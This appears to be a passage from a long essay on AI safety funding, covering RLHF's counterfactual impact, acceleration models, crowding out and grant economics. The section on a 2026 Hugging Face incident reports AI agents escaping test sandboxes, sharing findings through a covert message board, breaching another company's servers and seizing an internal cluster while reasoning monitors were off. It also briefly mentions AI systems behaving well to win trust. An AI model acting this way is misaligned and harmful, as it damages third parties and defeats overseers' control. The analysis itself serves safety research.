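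Christiano's point about substitutes provides one. Suppose that without RLHF, companies would have made their chatbots presentable with imitation and a collection of crude fixes. They would have earned much the same revenue, so RLHF would have added little acceleration. But the crude fixes would have given safety researchers nothing to build on. Christiano said he wanted to push people towards something cleaner and more flexible, with a reward that developers could change. In this scenario, a_C is small and a_S is large, even though companies wanted the product all along.

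This is why the argument about Bing mattered. If imitation would have produced an equally successful chatbot, RLHF changed the method more than the product, and Christiano's asymmetry holds. But RLHF also made the product available sooner if a chatbot trained by imitation would have been too embarrassing to sell. The later evidence that Lambert describes suggests that the asymmetry is weaker than Christiano supposed, but not absent.

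### Slow markets and shared reasoning

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that it is dangerous to claim that advancing capabilities matters little if others will soon do the same. They quoted Christiano's post as an example of this claim.

They objected that market opportunities are noticed only when people with the right knowledge compete hard to exploit them. Few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. Something that seems obvious to a safety researcher may therefore go unused for years. The Conjecture researchers gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They said that a small circle around the game *AI Dungeon* knew about it for a few years before it spread, and that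 this delay had greatly slowed progress.

A commenter disputed the example, arguing that chain-of-thought prompting became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, that people inside the laboratories had often discussed it, and that it was an obvious thing to try on math problems. If so, the delay had almost no effect, because the idea would have been of little use earlier.

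The history of RLHF gives the Conjecture researchers some support. If companies doubted the method even after a hit product had drawn attention to it, they would hardly have rushed to develop it on their own. But once its value was clear, other researchers moved quickly. In May 2023 a paper introduced direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train on the same kind of human choices, and by the end of the year it was becoming common in openly available models. Its inventors started from the mathematics of RLHF, so this example can't show how long RLHF itself would otherwise have taken to appear. When companies are slow to act, research brings a result forward by more time, perhaps years instead of months, but their slowness doesn't show that the result would never have arrived.

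The Conjecture researchers also warned that if every alignment researcher reasoned like Christiano, their small accelerations would add up. Suppose ten safety teams could each develop a method, and each correctly believes that another will do so if it holds back. Each team's individual contribution to the acceleration is then zero, but if no company is interested, the ten teams together are responsible for all of it. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a participant made the related point that individual impacts needn't add up to the total. If neither of two people would have founded a company without the other, each is responsible for the whole company, and their impacts add up to twice its value.

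It therefore matters who would do the work instead. If a payment company would build the cheating detector for its own reasons, safety funders can't prevent the acceleration even by agreeing among themselves, and each can treat it as inevitable. If another safety team would build it with a safety grant, funders should ask what would happen if they all refused. Evidence of commercial demand helps distinguish these cases because it suggests that the work doesn't depend on safety funding.

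One reply to the Conjecture post avoids the problem by estimating the effect of all safety researchers together. It multiplies three numbers:

Harm relative to benefit = A × B × C

A is the fraction of AI researchers who work on safety, between 1% and 10%. B is how much they accelerate capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, which the commenter put at 10. With these numbers, the side effects cancel between 1% and 10% of the benefits of safety research. The commenter's best guess was about 1%, because AI progress also depends on things other than research, such as computing power.

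Most of the disagreement is about B. The commenter thought that many people in the field would put it at 1, or even at 10 for what they consider good alignment work. With B at 1 and A at 10%, the side effects would cancel the whole benefit. An average is also a poor guide to an exceptional project. Someone could accept 10% for safety research in general and still believe that RLHF advanced capabilities far more than an ordinary capabilities project of the same size.

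### Does an early gain compound?

The Conjecture researchers' remaining objection was that small gains grow over time. They drew two curves of exponential progress, one starting slightly above the other, and showed the higher curve reaching a dangerous level of AI much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the "slight" increase in the graph was enormous. It cut the remaining time by a third to a half, which would take as much progress as everyone else combined would make in the time saved.

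Shah also argued that compounding makes no difference if progress really is exponential. His model was:

dC/dt = kC

C is the level of capabilities, t is time and k is a constant, so capabilities grow at the same percentage rate however advanced they are. Suppose the rate is 10% a year and a grant produces a method that raises capabilities by 1%. The rest of the field would have needed about 36 days to make that much progress. If nobody else would ever have found the method, every later milestone arrives about 36 days sooner, including the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. The time gap stays the same, although the gap between the two levels of capability widens as both grow, which makes the graph look alarming.

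Now suppose that another team would have found the same method a year later. For that year, the world with the grant is 36 days ahead. Then the other team makes its discovery, capabilities in the world without the grant also jump by 1%, and the two worlds are level from then on. If the threshold is reached after that point, the grant does not change its date. The growth rate is the same at every level of C, so being ahead for a year does not speed up later progress.

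One of the Conjecture researchers answered Shah with an example about money. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment today, and that sum grows at 20% a year, it will be worth about $12 billion in ten years. But Shah asked why the discovery should add the same amount whenever someone makes it. If it adds 1% to a total of $200 billion today, it will add 1% to about $1.2 trillion in ten years, which is also $12 billion. Making the discovery early leaves a lasting lead only if it adds a fixed sum instead of a fixed percentage. In the example with 10% growth, a fixed gain equal to 1% of today's capabilities, made a year early, would bring the threshold forward by about three and a half days.

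Another commenter suggested that compounding might matter if growth were hyperbolic, which means that it gets faster as capabilities rise. A simple version is:

dC/dt = kC²

The percentage growth rate is now kC, so doubling capabilities doubles the rate. This might describe a world in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Under this equation, C becomes infinite after a time 1/(kC), which no real technology could do, but we can use that date for the threshold. If it is ten years away, capabilities initially grow at 10% a year, as before.

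A 1% gain that nobody else would have made cuts the remaining time from 10 years to 10/1.01, or 9.901 years. This saves about 36 days, the same as in the exponential model. If another team would have made the same gain a year later, the nine years remaining at that point would fall to 9/1.01, or 8.911, for a total of 9.911 years. The grant therefore brings the threshold forward by about 3.6 days, because progress is 1% faster with the grant than without it for one year. After that year the grant no longer makes progress faster, but the days already saved remain.

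| A 1% gain in capabilities that others would have made... | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth, ten years left |
|---|---|---|
| one year later | No change | 3.6 days sooner |
| five years later | No change | 18 days sooner |
| never | 36 days sooner | 36 days sooner |

In the hyperbolic model, the additional share a_C is the time advance divided by the time left, so an advance of one year with ten years left gives 0.1. Replaceability can therefore remove all of the acceleration or nine tenths of it, depending on how AI progress works. Compounding does not turn a small step into a large one in either model.

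By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT's release moved public interest in AI forward by a year and growth is hyperbolic, Christiano's lower figure of one week saved implies that AI progress was about 2% faster during that year, and Habryka's lower figure of eight weeks implies about 18%. If people would have discovered how good language models were within a few months anyway, as Christiano expected, progress must have been faster still during those months to save the same time.

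Preliminary work by AI Impacts, a research group, fits exponential growth better than hyperbolic growth. A commenter from the group reported that large past advances in AI and other technologies did not seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterwards. But the data were limited, the group had done no rigorous statistics, and it had looked mostly at trends already close to exponential. The work also dates from before AI systems could do much research, and the exponential model becomes less reassuring as they do more of it.

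### Applying the models to safety

Safety knowledge may also grow exponentially. In that case, funding a safety method that others would have found before the threshold makes the world no safer when the threshold arrives. So a_S is zero for the final danger, just as a_C is zero in the exponential model of capabilities, and the symmetry objection is correct. The grant still protects people who use AI in the meantime, which may be a good enough reason to make it.

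If both fields grow hyperbolically with the same time left, a one-year advance makes both shares 0.1. Suppose a method would add 1% to safety knowledge but only 0.05% to capabilities. Finding it a year early gains 3.6 days of safety progress and brings dangerous AI forward by about 0.2 days. If a day of acceleration is ten times as bad as a day of safety progress is good, the grant does about twice as much good as harm. The ratio would be the same without any replacements, because equal shares reduce both effects by the same factor.

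The danger is that capability advances speed up further capabilities research while safety knowledge doesn't speed up further safety research. The early method would then bring dangerous AI forward by a few hours without making the world any safer when it arrived. That could happen if companies assign most of their AI researchers to capabilities. If they assign enough of them to safety, an early safety gain could also speed up further safety research.

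### What was waiting for RLHF

These models treat every step as separate, but some research can't begin until earlier research has finished. Suppose AI will become dangerous in ten years. Debate between AI systems would make it safer, but takes four years to develop once RLHF is available. If companies would have developed RLHF in year seven, debate would be ready in year eleven, which is too late. A grant that brings RLHF forward to year five makes debate ready in year nine. Without the grant, RLHF would still have arrived in time but debate would not, so the grant's impact includes the whole benefit of debate. Christiano made a similar point when he said it was valuable to develop RLHF early to get started on the next thing.

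Yet he conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models like GPT-3, and began to work only with later ones. He found this the most convincing argument against his work, since safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to smaller models. He had expected debate and similar techniques to give interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the required model size by a factor of about 100. In the example above, if the models are too small for debate until year seven, having RLHF in year five gains nothing.

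Companies also had follow-on work waiting. According to Lambert, RLHF led them to invest more in reinforcement learning for large language models. They then rewarded models for answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, which produced the reasoning models that OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek made famous. RLHF itself mostly improved the style of a model's answers, with a smaller gain in abilities, but the reasoning methods directly raised performance in mathematics and programming, which is much closer to what safety funders fear. The argument in 2023 was mostly about chatbots and investment, so it largely left out reasoning models, which may be the most important side effect of RLHF.

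It is uncertain how much of that side effect to attribute to RLHF. Developers can now train a language model on mathematical problems by reinforcement learning without using RLHF first, so the later methods did not strictly depend on it. But their developers drew heavily on its ideas and software, and on the confidence that reinforcement learning was worth the expense. Without RLHF, companies would probably have reached reasoning models later, though with a shorter delay than if the later methods had required RLHF.

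If companies can start their follow-on work a year early, dangerous AI may still arrive less than a year early, because progress also depends on making chips, building products and training researchers, which all take time. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. The commenter also valued time close to that point more than time now, because researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the half year gained later makes up for the year lost now.

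The commenter thought faster progress had been good for safety until about GPT-3 and probably harmful since. The Conjecture researchers would have put the change at about GPT-2. Christiano and his colleagues did most of their early work on RLHF before GPT-3 came out in 2020, so on the commenter's view even the acceleration this work caused may have been harmless or useful. A funder of similar work today would have to assume that acceleration is harmful and that companies are better prepared to build on the results than they were in 2017.

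## How do companies respond when someone else pays for safety work?

The worry about RLHF was that companies would use what safety researchers gave them. A grant can also change a company's behaviour before the research produces anything to use. Suppose the payment company has budgeted £150,000 for a cheating detector when it hears that a foundation is funding the university team. It can cancel its own project, wait for the team's paper and spend the money on a more capable shopping agent. Economists call it crowding out when a company spends less on work because someone else is paying for it. If the company cancels the whole project, the grant adds no safety research and may speed up capabilities.

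### When a safety dollar earns as much as a capabilities dollar

The 2026 forum post that put the impact of commercially motivated safety work at roughly zero relies on a simple model of how an AI company divides its money. In this model, safety research is worth money to the company, but the first few million dollars prevent the most embarrassing failures and later millions achieve less. The company therefore keeps funding safety until another dollar spent on it would earn no more than one spent on capabilities.

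Some invented numbers show why outside money then makes no difference. Suppose that when total safety spending stands at s million dollars, one more dollar of it earns the company 20/s dollars, while another dollar on capabilities always earns $2. The company stops where:

20/s = 2

So s is 10, and the company spends $10 million on safety. If a charity pays for $3 million of equally useful research, the company reaches the same stopping point after spending $7 million. Total safety spending remains $10 million, and the company has an extra $3 million for capabilities. The charity would have to spend more than $10 million to raise the total, because up to that point the company cuts its own safety spending by the same amount.

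The post's author doesn't think the freed money does much harm, because AI companies' safety budgets are small. A rough calculation supports this. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for capabilities research and a grant saves it $200,000, it can raise that budget by 0.002%. In the economic model described earlier, where quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, the company's progress speeds up by about 0.001%, or five minutes over a year. The author points out that published research can save money at every company that uses it, but even then the field would gain only minutes. Someone who trusts a company to spend the money well could count the saving as a benefit.

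The author also thinks that motives affect quality. People who care about preventing a catastrophe may do better work than what a company would have bought for commercial reasons. People who only want good scores may cover up a problem and leave a model that deceives its users. A funder who chooses a careful team might therefore improve safety research even if the company cuts its own spending by the full amount of the grant.

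The author also does not believe that ignoring crowding out has led funders into many bad decisions so far. Until recently, companies had little commercial reason to pay for work relevant to existential risk, so grants had little company money to replace. The author thinks this changed in the summer of 2026.

The company cuts its spending by the full $3 million only if the charity's research is a perfect substitute for its own. If each of the charity's dollars is worth only half as much to the company as one of its own, the company cuts $1.5 million and total spending rises. Outside research could also make the company's own safety work more productive. If it raised the return on each dollar by 30% without replacing any of the company's projects, the company would stop where 26/s = 2 and spend $13 million. Economists call this crowding in. The model can produce either a cut or an increase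 in the company's spending, so only evidence can show which is more common.

### Fewer failures, less pressure

The same post describes another way safety work can cancel itself out, which applies even to research that no company would have done. Visible failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more effort on safety. That prevents further failures, so the alarm fades and the effort falls again. The post compares this cycle to a thermostat. If people will tolerate about two embarrassing incidents a year, a grant that prevents one lets everybody relax until there are two again. A charity could escape this only if it were rich enough to pay for more safety than the alarm would have produced.

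The author admits that the thermostat works slowly and unevenly, and that it responds to visible failures, which may not reflect the real danger. For example, an AI system that behaves well to win trust would cause no alarm. The thermostat would also stop working once AI systems could take over, because the next failure might leave no chance to respond. The author would therefore welcome more warning signs now, and suspects that research which prevents them may even be slightly harmful. A severe but contained incident, for instance, might persuade governments to agree a treaty. The objection doesn't apply to research that has little effect on today's failures, such as ambitious alignment theory or ways to verify a treaty.

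This seems more convincing as a prediction about politics than as advice to funders. A funder who lets failures happen is betting that they will stay small and that people will learn the right lesson from them. The author acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that small early failures may prompt work that prevents large ones.

Some safety research also makes failures easier to see, so a grant for it raises the pressure on companies. A monitor that catches an agent breaking into a website gives the public a reason to worry and the company a chance to stop the agent. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the outside research lab Transluce found in September 2026 that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website.

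### What happened at Hugging Face

The post refers to an incident in which OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it in detail.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it never meant to release. It ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and tried to deny them internet access. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

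Agents that were stuck looked for a way to cheat. They got onto the internet through a service that supplied the sandboxes with software, and used the same service as a message board to share what they had found. One agent found login details for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed online. The agents used these and some previously unknown security flaws to break into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and take a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI noticed on July 19 and disclosed its involvement two days later.

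The incident fits the idea that companies protect what customers see. OpenAI applied strong safeguards to its public products but not to all of its internal tests. It later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could reduce how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

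OpenAI already had useful monitors but had not switched them on, so a grant to invent another would have done little to prevent this incident. A grant for outside inspectors to check where a company uses its safeguards might have achieved more.

The timing also supports the claim that companies respond to failures others can see. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden access to the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The large response came only after the agents attacked another company.

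### Did the incident raise spending on safety?

OpenAI put more resources into safety afterwards. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It described the costs and delays to its research as great, and said elsewhere that it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

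The only dollar estimate is for the investigation, on which OpenAI said it had spent 3 million hours of processor time. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) valued that time at $4 million to $15 million. None of these figures shows how much OpenAI's total safety budget rose, and the 20% figure covers computing power on some workloads, not the company's total spending.

It is also uncertain how much of the increase the incident caused. OpenAI's second reason was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve, and that it was also devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason. A company has a motive to say that it would have acted anyway, but more capable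 models would probably have forced some of these changes eventually.

Some evidence pointed the other way. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report from the same summer that OpenAI had divided the team's work among other groups. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders in these areas all reported to the head of safety.

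The effort lasted into the autumn, when there were more failures to respond to. Ortutay's timeline includes a disclosure on September 25 that OpenAI's agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, and another pause in training a day later. On September 28 the company delayed a new model because its researchers had raised safety concerns. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including Transluce and the evaluation group METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This roughly fits the thermostat analogy, but one company over five months is limited evidence.

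Other companies may have reacted less. TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. In October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also concluded that it would accept outside evaluators but would not slow its development alone. Companies write prospectuses for investors, so this one may understate what Anthropic would do for safety.

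When a company has stronger incentives to spend on safety, outside funding can crowd out more of its spending. In the invented example, suppose an incident doubles the value of safety to the company, so that it now stops spending where 40/s = 2. It spends $20 million instead of $10 million, and a charity can pay for up to $20 million of equally useful work without raising the total. Most of OpenAI's reported increase went to monitoring, containment and training models to stay within their instructions. If the forum model is right, those are the areas where a grant that made sense in early 2026 is most likely to have stopped making sense by the end of the year.

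### Grants that replaced private money

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies cut their own safety research when a charity pays for similar work. Economists have studied the same question for government grants to industry and have reached conflicting answers.

The result closest to the forum model comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which US government agencies give grants to small firms. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that the grants replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Firms that do more research also win more grants, so simply comparing winners with other firms would have been misleading. Wallsten instead used the size of each agency's SBIR budget. Agencies must spend the whole budget, so a firm whose field falls under an agency with a large one tends to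 win more awards, however innovative it is.

*The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten's summary for general readers, reports that each award of about $500,000 went with a fall of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending. Wallsten had data on 513 firms that had applied for larger awards between 1990 and 1992, but this estimate covers only the 81 that were publicly traded and so had to report their research spending. His statistics imply a 95% range from about $80,000 to $980,000, so the true effect could be anything from slight to nearly twice the grant. The awards had no effect on employment in the larger sample.

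Wallsten blamed the way officials chose projects. Under the programme's guidelines, they were supposed to look for technical merit and commercial potential, which private investors also look for. He argued that the government should not fund the most commercially appealing proposals, which is very close to the demand rule.

He also explained why officials would find this hard to follow. When government auditors noticed that the Defense Department's projects reached the market less often than those of other agencies, they asked whether the department should emphasize commercial success more. An official who funded only projects that nobody else wanted would have had fewer successes to show. A safety funder faces similar pressure if it tells donors that a leading AI company has adopted a method the funder paid for. Adoption shows that the method was useful, but it also suggests that the company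 might have developed the method anyway.

### Grants that drew private money in

Wallsten suggested that evaluators compare firms that just won a grant with firms that just missed one. Sabrina Howell did this for SBIR grants from the US Department of Energy. Department officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards there will be, and a separate office sets the cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be similar except for the grant.

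*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that an early-stage award about doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital. A working version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), used records of 7,436 firms and found that a $150,000 grant raised that chance from 10% to 19%, and the chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. One winner, Oscilla Power, tested a device for generating electricity from ocean waves with its grant, and raised $1.6 million from investors six months after winning the grant.

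Howell concluded that the money itself helped, because it paid for a prototype that showed investors the technology worked. Investors should have learned very little about a firm's quality from the award, since the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would do well. The follow-up grants of up to $1 million had little or no effect on venture capital, and many of the most promising firms no longer needed them.

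The benefits went mostly to young firms that were short of money. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, reports that a grant's effect on patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, fell by 20% with each previous award the firm had won. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a survey of her own work, Howell says the awards do appear to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. Her findings and Wallsten's therefore conflict less than they seem to, because Wallsten could measure research spending only at listed companies, which can raise money from shareholders, while many of Howell's firms could not get started without a grant.

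Medical research provides a different comparison because the public money goes mostly to scientists outside industry. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund applications in order of their scores until the money runs out. In a given year, a research area may happen to have more of its borderline applications just above the cut-off than just below it, so it gets more money than expected for reasons that have little to do with its promise.

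Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area leads to 2.7 more patents by private companies. They counted every patent in the area, including those that did not build on NIH research, so any inventions that companies abandoned because of the public money would have reduced the total. If public money had fully replaced private effort, the increase would have been zero. The 95% range is wide, from about zero to 5.4, but another method gave a more precise estimate of 3.2. The study did not measure company budgets, so companies may still have cut some of their spending while getting more from the rest.

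Defence research gives the most direct evidence on spending. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that when government-funded research in an industry or firm rises by 10%, privately funded research rises by 5% to 6%. Governments might put money into industries that were about to grow anyway, so the published version (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) used predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on an industry's prospects. The data covered industries in many rich countries and individual firms in France.

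The same percentage can mean very different amounts of money. If the government spends $10 million in an industry where companies spend $100 million, an extra $1 million of public money leads companies to spend another $5 million to $6 million. If the government spends $100 million and companies spend $10 million, an extra $10 million of public money leads companies to spend only about another $500,000.

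The forum model assumes that a company can already pay for every project worth doing, and that outside research is a substitute for its own. Wallsten's listed firms probably came close to meeting these assumptions, but Howell's startups could not pay for their prototypes, and the medical and defence research probably gave companies new things to work on. The studies also measured different outcomes, so they don't give a safety funder a single rate of crowding out to use in a formula.

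### Offsets for wind farms that needed no help

All of these studies measured the effects of grants after they were made. Officials in the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, had to judge in advance which projects would go ahead without help. The scheme let developers in poorer countries sell carbon offsets for projects that reduced emissions, but only if the projects depended on income from the offsets. Developers had to explain in writing why a project needed that income, and independent auditors checked the explanation before a board approved the project.

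Raphael Calel and three colleagues tested these judgements in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2025), using data on 1,350 wind farms in India. They looked for approved wind farms that seemed more profitable than others that investors had built without offsets. If the less profitable farm was worth building without offsets, the more profitable one very likely was too. They estimated that at least 52% of the approved offsets went to projects that would very likely have gone ahead anyway. The method identifies only the clearest cases, so the real share may be higher.

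The mistakes wasted money and also increased emissions. Polluters bought the offsets so that they could emit more, and when the wind farm would have been built anyway, nothing balanced the extra emissions. Paying for safety work that a company would otherwise have funded would do similar damage if the company spent the savings on capabilities. But an offset permits a fixed amount of extra pollution by design, while the money freed by one safety grant is tiny compared with an AI company's budget.

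### What carries over to AI companies

The wind farms are a warning to any funder that asks applicants whether somebody else would pay. Applicants to a safety funder have good reason to say nobody would, and they often know more than the funder about the companies in their field. The funder can at least find out how often it has been wrong. Most funders have a list of projects they narrowly rejected, like some of the borderline applications the Long-Term Future Fund described, and could check what became of them. If companies soon did most of that work, the funder has probably been paying for too much work that it could have left to them. No safety funder seems to have published such a comparison. The sample would be small, but it would give more direct evidence than any study of energy grants.

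Wallsten's finding of full replacement applies less well to university grants than to company grants. A firm that wins an SBIR award receives the money and can cut its own budget immediately. The payment company in our example receives no money, so it can save only if it hears about the university's project in time, trusts the team to finish and accepts that its rivals will read the same paper. If it needs a detector before its agents go on sale at Christmas, it will probably build one anyway.

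Grants paid directly to a large AI company would be much more like the awards to Wallsten's listed firms. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus and still had $131 billion. Such a company has no cash shortage for a grant to relieve, though it may be short of computing power or experienced researchers. A new nonprofit with two employees and an untested idea is more like Howell's energy startups, and a small first grant may help it attract other money.

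Medical and defence research suggest that outside work can also lead companies to do more of their own, as Delaney and colleagues expected for control. Economists usually welcome such an increase, but a safety funder has to ask what kind of research the companies add. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. That is still useful to a health agency, but if half of the company research that grew out of a safety grant were on capabilities, the funder might prefer that the grant had led companies to do less research of their own.

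When private money replaces a grant, it also matters who owns the results. Howell's survey describes a study of researchers at 22 American universities who lost federal funding. They published less, especially basic and widely cited work, but became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent. This was partly because companies had stepped in, and companies usually want rights over what they pay for. A payment company that funded the university team in place of a foundation might want the same rights over the detector.

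## When should a funder pay for work that companies want?

So far, the payment company's interest has counted against the cheating detector or not counted at all, but some researchers would count it in the detector's favour. Safety research prevents harm only if somebody uses it, and companies are more likely to use a method that also improves their products. A funder who accepts this argument should look for work that companies want, which is the opposite of the demand rule.

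Favoring work that companies want can be reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of two methods would add 20 points of safety if the leading companies adopted it. Companies have an 80% chance of adopting the method they want and a 20% chance of adopting the other, which has no buyers. The expected safety gains, S, are 16 and 4. If a_S, the share of the safety gain that would not happen without the grant, is 0.9 for the unwanted method, a grant for it is worth 3.6 points. A grant for the wanted method is worth more if its a_S is above 0.225. So even if companies would produce three quarters of the benefit without the grant, the wanted method would be the better one to fund, before counting side effects.

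### Safety that makes a better product

AE Studio, a technology consultancy that also does alignment research, argued for this kind of work in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). An alignment tax is whatever extra resources it takes to build an aligned AI system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. People usually hope this tax will be close to zero, but AE Studio hopes for a negative tax, where the properties that make a system safe also make it more capable. Companies would then have to adopt the safe design to keep up with their rivals, even if they didn't care about the risk.

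AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which made chatbots both less toxic and more useful. AE Studio thinks the leading companies adopted it mostly because they could not compete without it. It also quotes 2022 research by Anthropic, in which this kind of training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Anyone who had tried the method only on small models would have concluded that making a model safer makes it less capable.

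Another example is OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, which was better at multi-step problems and did about four times as well on a difficult jailbreak-resistance test. AE Studio counts this as good news for both alignment and capabilities. But reasoning models may also be the most important way RLHF accelerated AI, so a funder who fears acceleration could cite the same example against the argument.

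One of several objections from readers was that RLHF improves a model by whatever standard the raters apply. If a company told raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and some customers would prefer it because it refused less. The safety part of the training may therefore still make the model slightly less useful, with the larger benefit of the rest hiding the loss. AE Studio replied that RLHF does far more to a model's behaviour than add refusals, and that its gains in safety and usefulness are hard to separate.

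Another reader noted that safety research can make AI more useful on average while a safe version of very powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio agreed. A company might adopt ten safety methods because they improve its chatbot, but skip an eleventh that would prevent a catastrophe without improving the chatbot.

A third objection was about cost. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a safety method that improves its product by two points, or on ordinary capability research that improves it by five. If it chooses the safety method, its product improves but ends up three points worse than it could have been. AE Studio answered that some alignment methods may be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities.

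If some alignment methods have a negative alignment tax, meaning that they improve the product, companies have a good reason to pay for them. The argument for a negative alignment tax helps a funder judge which research is worth doing, but it is little help in deciding who should fund it. The more a method improves the product, the more likely companies are to adopt it, but also to develop it without a grant. A donor can make the most difference while the benefit to the product is still uncertain, as it was for RLHF in 2017.

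### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

AE Studio supported its case with a survey it had run earlier in 2024. About 70% of the alignment researchers who responded disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents also overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities. If grant applicants make the same mistake, some may be holding back good proposals because the work has commercial uses.

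*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) describes a survey of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Participants rated statements on a five-point scale, first giving their own view and then predicting the community's.

The statement's wording makes the 70% figure less informative than it looks. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so a researcher who would accept a 1% chance but not a 50% chance should disagree with the statement. Two participants complained that the questions on this subject were unclear. The survey also didn't ask whether a charity should pay for research that companies want.

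The sample may be unrepresentative too. One critic, who quit the survey partway through, suspected that a long questionnaire from a little-known company would attract mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. But having at least one respondent from each of these employers doesn't show that the sample was balanced. AE Studio described the respondents as more than one hundred grant-funded researchers, but the donations it lists account for only 93 people on the alignment side. The respondents also had an interest in the answer, because a ban on research with side effects could end their grants.

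More than 60% of the same sample supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so most of them cared about acceleration. AE Studio infers that they think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research adds very little to the pace. That is plausible and close to Christiano's view, but AE Studio did not ask them why.

### The case for safety start-ups

AE Studio proposed in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) that more people work on safety by founding companies. Investors have far more money than charities, and customers soon tell a company whether its product works. AE Studio accepted that such companies might advance capabilities, but thought the effect would be negligible because so many more people already work on capabilities directly.

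The idea returned in 2026 as donors prepared to give much larger sums. Carol notes in *Don't default to nonprofit* that a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds, while a business can learn from its sales within days. She also doubts that funders could hire a hundred times as many grantmakers if safety funding grew a hundredfold. She calculates that tax relief on donations makes a nonprofit about 59% richer, but she would give that up for an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold. That chance raises an organisation's expected size by 90%, so her arithmetic is right if the good an organisation does grows in proportion to its size.

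Carol advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. If some can, she suggests that founders consider charging them, and rely on donations only when nobody can pay. She doesn't claim that profit proves a company is useful to the world. Businesses are paid only for benefits they can withhold from people who don't pay, and their goals tend to drift towards whatever brings in money.

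That is almost the demand rule, but addressed to founders instead of donors. If every safety organisation with willing customers followed it, donors could leave it to customers to fund those organisations. A grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, speaking personally, agreed that founders should consider starting businesses but thought Carol had understated the disadvantages. The grantmaker also saw no case for giving charitable money to companies that are already very rich.

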